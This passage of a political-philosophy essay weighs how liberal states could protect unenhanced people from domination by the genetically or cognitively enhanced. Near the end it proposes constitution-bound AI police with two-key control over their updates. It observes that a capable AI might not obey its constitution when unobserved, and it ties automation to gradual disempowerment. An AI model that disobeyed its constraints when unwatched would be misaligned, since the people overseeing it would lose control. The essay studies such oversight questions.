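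Relational egalitarians care more about whether citizens can deal with one another as equals than about who caused a disadvantage. They would expect the gap between enhanced and unenhanced people to lead to domination and would want the state to prevent this, presumably by restricting enhancement. But many liberals think the state should be neutral between citizens' ideas of a good life, and a restriction would favour people who believe that altering genes is wrong. The state could stay neutral by leaving enhancement alone, but then the hierarchy would form. Bognar thinks it would not help to call the result structural injustice, meaning harm that arises when many people pursue their own aims within accepted rules, because the state would still have to coerce the unenhanced or reward them for being irrational. He concludes only that the standard liberal theories have difficulty explaining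 what is wrong with the inequality, not that it is harmless.

The conflict with neutrality is less severe if the state leaves enhancement clinics open and limits what enhanced people can do with their advantage. Plain ballots, rules against discrimination and a tax-funded income do not imply that enhancement is good or bad. The government could justify them as ways to stop one group of citizens from dominating another. The same reasoning would justify protecting the enhanced if the unenhanced came to dominate.

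### Children, and people with good reasons

Bognar mentions parents' choices only in passing, but they change the result. If enhancement works only before birth, everyone born unenhanced after it becomes available is unenhanced because of somebody else's decision, which is bad luck on any version of luck egalitarianism. Within two or three generations, that would be true of nearly all the unenhanced.

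Parents who declined embryo selection might argue that their daughter has lost nothing, because a different embryo would have become a different child. Luck egalitarians can answer that they compare her with other people, not with another life she might have had. The parents' argument is even weaker if they declined gene editing, because the edited embryo would probably still have become her.

*The Case for Enhancing People* (Bailey, 2011) defends parents who enhance their children by arguing that any child could be presumed to consent to a 20-point rise in IQ. If this is right, a child whose parents refused has missed something she would have wanted. Compensation could go directly to her, so that her parents would gain nothing by refusing. It could include extra teaching, a fund that opens when she turns 18, and free access to any treatment that still works in adults.

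Bognar also assumes that enhancement is unquestionably beneficial, and that anyone who refuses it is therefore resisting the evidence. The benefits of real treatments would seldom be so clear. Two people who agree that an implant carries a 1-in-500 risk of a lasting personality change can reasonably make different decisions about it. A patient may also worry about depending on the manufacturer. Second Sight, an American company, sold implants that gave some blind people limited sight, then nearly went out of business in 2020 and left them without support for the devices in their eyes.

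Someone who refuses enhancement for reasons like these has still made a choice, so a strict luck egalitarian might offer them nothing. But if a state compensates people injured by enhancements, as many countries do for vaccines, it would cover losses from accepting enhancement and ignore losses from refusing it, though both are reasonable gambles. If it compensated only people who refused for good reasons, officials would have to judge those reasons, and the officials might well be enhanced. Paying everyone the same income avoids that inquiry, but it also supports some people who refused for foolish reasons.

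### Bailey's confidence in present institutions

A state could accept all these duties and later stop performing them. Bailey thinks liberal democracies can prevent this with the institutions they already have, such as equal laws and limits on majorities. He considers the fear that enhanced people might see the rest as "fit for slavery or slaughter", a phrase from the legal scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi. He replies that unenhanced humans have often thought this about one another, and that liberal institutions, as they spread, increasingly restrained technologically superior groups from destroying weaker ones. He sees no reason in principle why that restraint should end.

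He also expects the gap to be small. The first enhancements would be pills and injections that nearly everyone could get, and gene editing would mostly give children advantages that others already have naturally. People would choose traits that helped them cooperate, partly because anyone could check a stranger's reputation in seconds.

Bailey's history is broadly right, but it has a second explanation. As liberal institutions spread, governments also came to depend on mass armies, taxpayers and skilled workers, so rulers may have respected people's rights partly because they needed their help. The two causes are hard to separate in the historical record because they grew together. AI could separate them by removing the need for people's help while leaving the institutions in place.

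### When a promise holds

Some enhanced people would keep their promises because they thought it right. To see what would happen if they did not, treat the enhanced as a single group that cares only about its own interests. It will keep a promise to the unenhanced as long as

*G* < *R* + *C* + *S*,

where *G* is what it would gain by breaking the promise, *R* is what resistance would cost it, *C* is the value of the cooperation it would lose, and *S* is the cost of sanctions from outside. The table uses invented figures, in billions of dollars a year.

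| Situation | *G* | *R* | *C* | *S* | Total losses | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The enhanced need unenhanced soldiers and workers | 60 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 110 | Holds |
| Machines replace the soldiers and police | 60 | 5 | 50 | 20 | 75 | Holds |
| Machines replace the workers too | 60 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 30 | Fails |

Resistance threatens a government most when its own forces refuse to act. The hardliners' coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament. Armed robots built to obey would carry out such an order, and a government that used them against an angry crowd would risk only a few damaged machines.

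People can exert pressure without weapons by withdrawing their cooperation. In October 1975 about 90 per cent of Icelandic women stopped work for a day, at home as well as in paid jobs, and the next year parliament passed a law on equal rights. A general strike by unenhanced people can halve a country's output if they do half of its work, but hardly anyone will notice if they do only 2 per cent. The same loss of leverage is the mechanism behind gradual disempowerment, which affects all humans instead of one group.

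Outside sanctions would last longer. But a country whose machines made nearly everything it needed would lose little from an embargo, and other enhanced governments might not want to impose one.

The enhanced could also break a promise gradually. If they cut the guaranteed income by 2 per cent a year, no single cut would be worth a revolt, but after 35 years less than half would remain (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49).

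### Rights entrenched before the gap opens

The best time to protect a right from repeal by an ordinary majority is before anyone has much to lose from it. Chile's lower house approved its amendment by 143 votes to none, with one abstention, when few Chileans owned brain-reading devices and no large industry depended on them. The vote would probably be much closer if half the country's employers already relied on implants.

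Entrenching a right in a constitution does not ensure that anyone will enforce it. After the American Civil War, federal troops helped protect Black voters in the South for several years. The constitutional right to vote remained unchanged after the troops withdrew, but the number of Black registered voters in Louisiana fell from more than 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

An entrenched rule can still make it riskier to break a promise, because it helps people recognise a breach and resist it at the same time. To do this, the rule must be specific. Citizens could argue for years about whether a government had "respected the dignity of the unenhanced", but anybody can see whether a polling station has a ballot they can read. If payments could never legally fall below a stated share of national income, people could detect the annual 2 per cent cut in its first year.

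Rules written early may not suit the technology that later develops. Belisario and colleagues doubt that either constitutions or ordinary laws are suitable for regulating neurotechnology, and prefer technical guidelines that officials can revise as they learn. Such guidelines would work well for headset safety but would be risky for the rights of the unenhanced, because officials could weaken them as quickly as they could improve them. A constitution could require a result, such as a court hearing that an adult without an implant can follow, and let regulators decide how to achieve it.

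### Owning and commanding the machines

Shares in AI companies, data centres and robot factories would give the unenhanced an income that did not depend on their work. Alaska's oil fund shows why ownership needs protection too. The state constitution has protected the fund's capital since 1976, but not the yearly dividend paid to residents. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

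Ownership can even make a promise less secure. Suppose that, in the table's last row, the unenhanced own machines that earn $30 billion a year. If the enhanced can seize them, the gain from breaking the promise rises from 60 to 90, while the losses stay at 30. Ownership deters seizure only if the owners can withhold something the enhanced cannot quickly replace, such as electricity or advanced chips. The shares would also have to be impossible to sell, because otherwise an enhanced trader could buy most of them in a bad year.

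AI systems bound to uphold the constitution could restore some of the resistance that automation removes. Robot police could refuse an unlawful order, as the soldiers did in Moscow. Suppose each system has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly obeying. If an illegal operation needs three independently built systems, the chance that all of them obey is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000, but it may be close to 1 in 10 if all three run copies of the same model.

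Inglese and Lavazza propose a similar safeguard for brain devices. They point out that declaring a right does not guarantee that others will respect it, and they want every device to detect and block unauthorised reading or alteration of the brain. They accept that this could be expensive and delay new products.

Such safeguards depend on who controls their updates. An enhanced government that could not get its robots to break the law might rewrite their instructions instead. Requiring two keys for any change, one held by a body that the unenhanced elect, would make that harder, though the body's members would need AI auditors to explain what the change did. The systems would also need a court to interpret the constitution, which would make control of the court more valuable. Present methods cannot guarantee that a very capable AI will obey its constitution when nobody can check.

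### Rivals and relatives

The enhanced would have rivalries among themselves, and these could help protect the unenhanced. In a legislature with 45 members from one enhanced party, 35 from another and 20 unenhanced members, either enhanced party could win a vote with unenhanced support. Competition between parties has extended rights before. In 1867 a British Conservative government, hoping to outdo the Liberals, gave the vote to many working men in the towns and roughly doubled the electorate.

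The two enhanced parties could also combine their 80 votes to take the vote away from the unenhanced group they had been competing for. In the American South of the 1890s, Democrats and Populists both sought Black votes, and many politicians from both parties later supported laws that disenfranchised Black voters. Rivalry between enhanced factions also protects the unenhanced only while votes decide who governs. If the factions settled their disputes with robot armies, neither would need unenhanced allies.

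Family ties give the enhanced a reason to care about the unenhanced that does not depend on their usefulness. The first people enhanced before birth would mostly have unenhanced parents, but their grandchildren might have no close unenhanced relatives unless the two groups kept marrying each other. Bailey discusses a proposal to give children an extra pair of artificial chromosomes, which would prevent them from having fertile offspring with an ordinary partner. He thinks genetic engineering could solve that problem. Regulators could avoid it by approving heritable enhancements only if they left people able to have fertile children with anyone.

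Affection does not reliably produce equal rights, however. Many men who voted against women's suffrage loved their wives and daughters, and often believed they were protecting them. An enhanced son might believe the same if he asked a court for control of his mother's savings. Family feeling would be most useful early on, when the enhanced might accept limits on their own power for the sake of unenhanced parents who would live under whatever rules their children agreed to.
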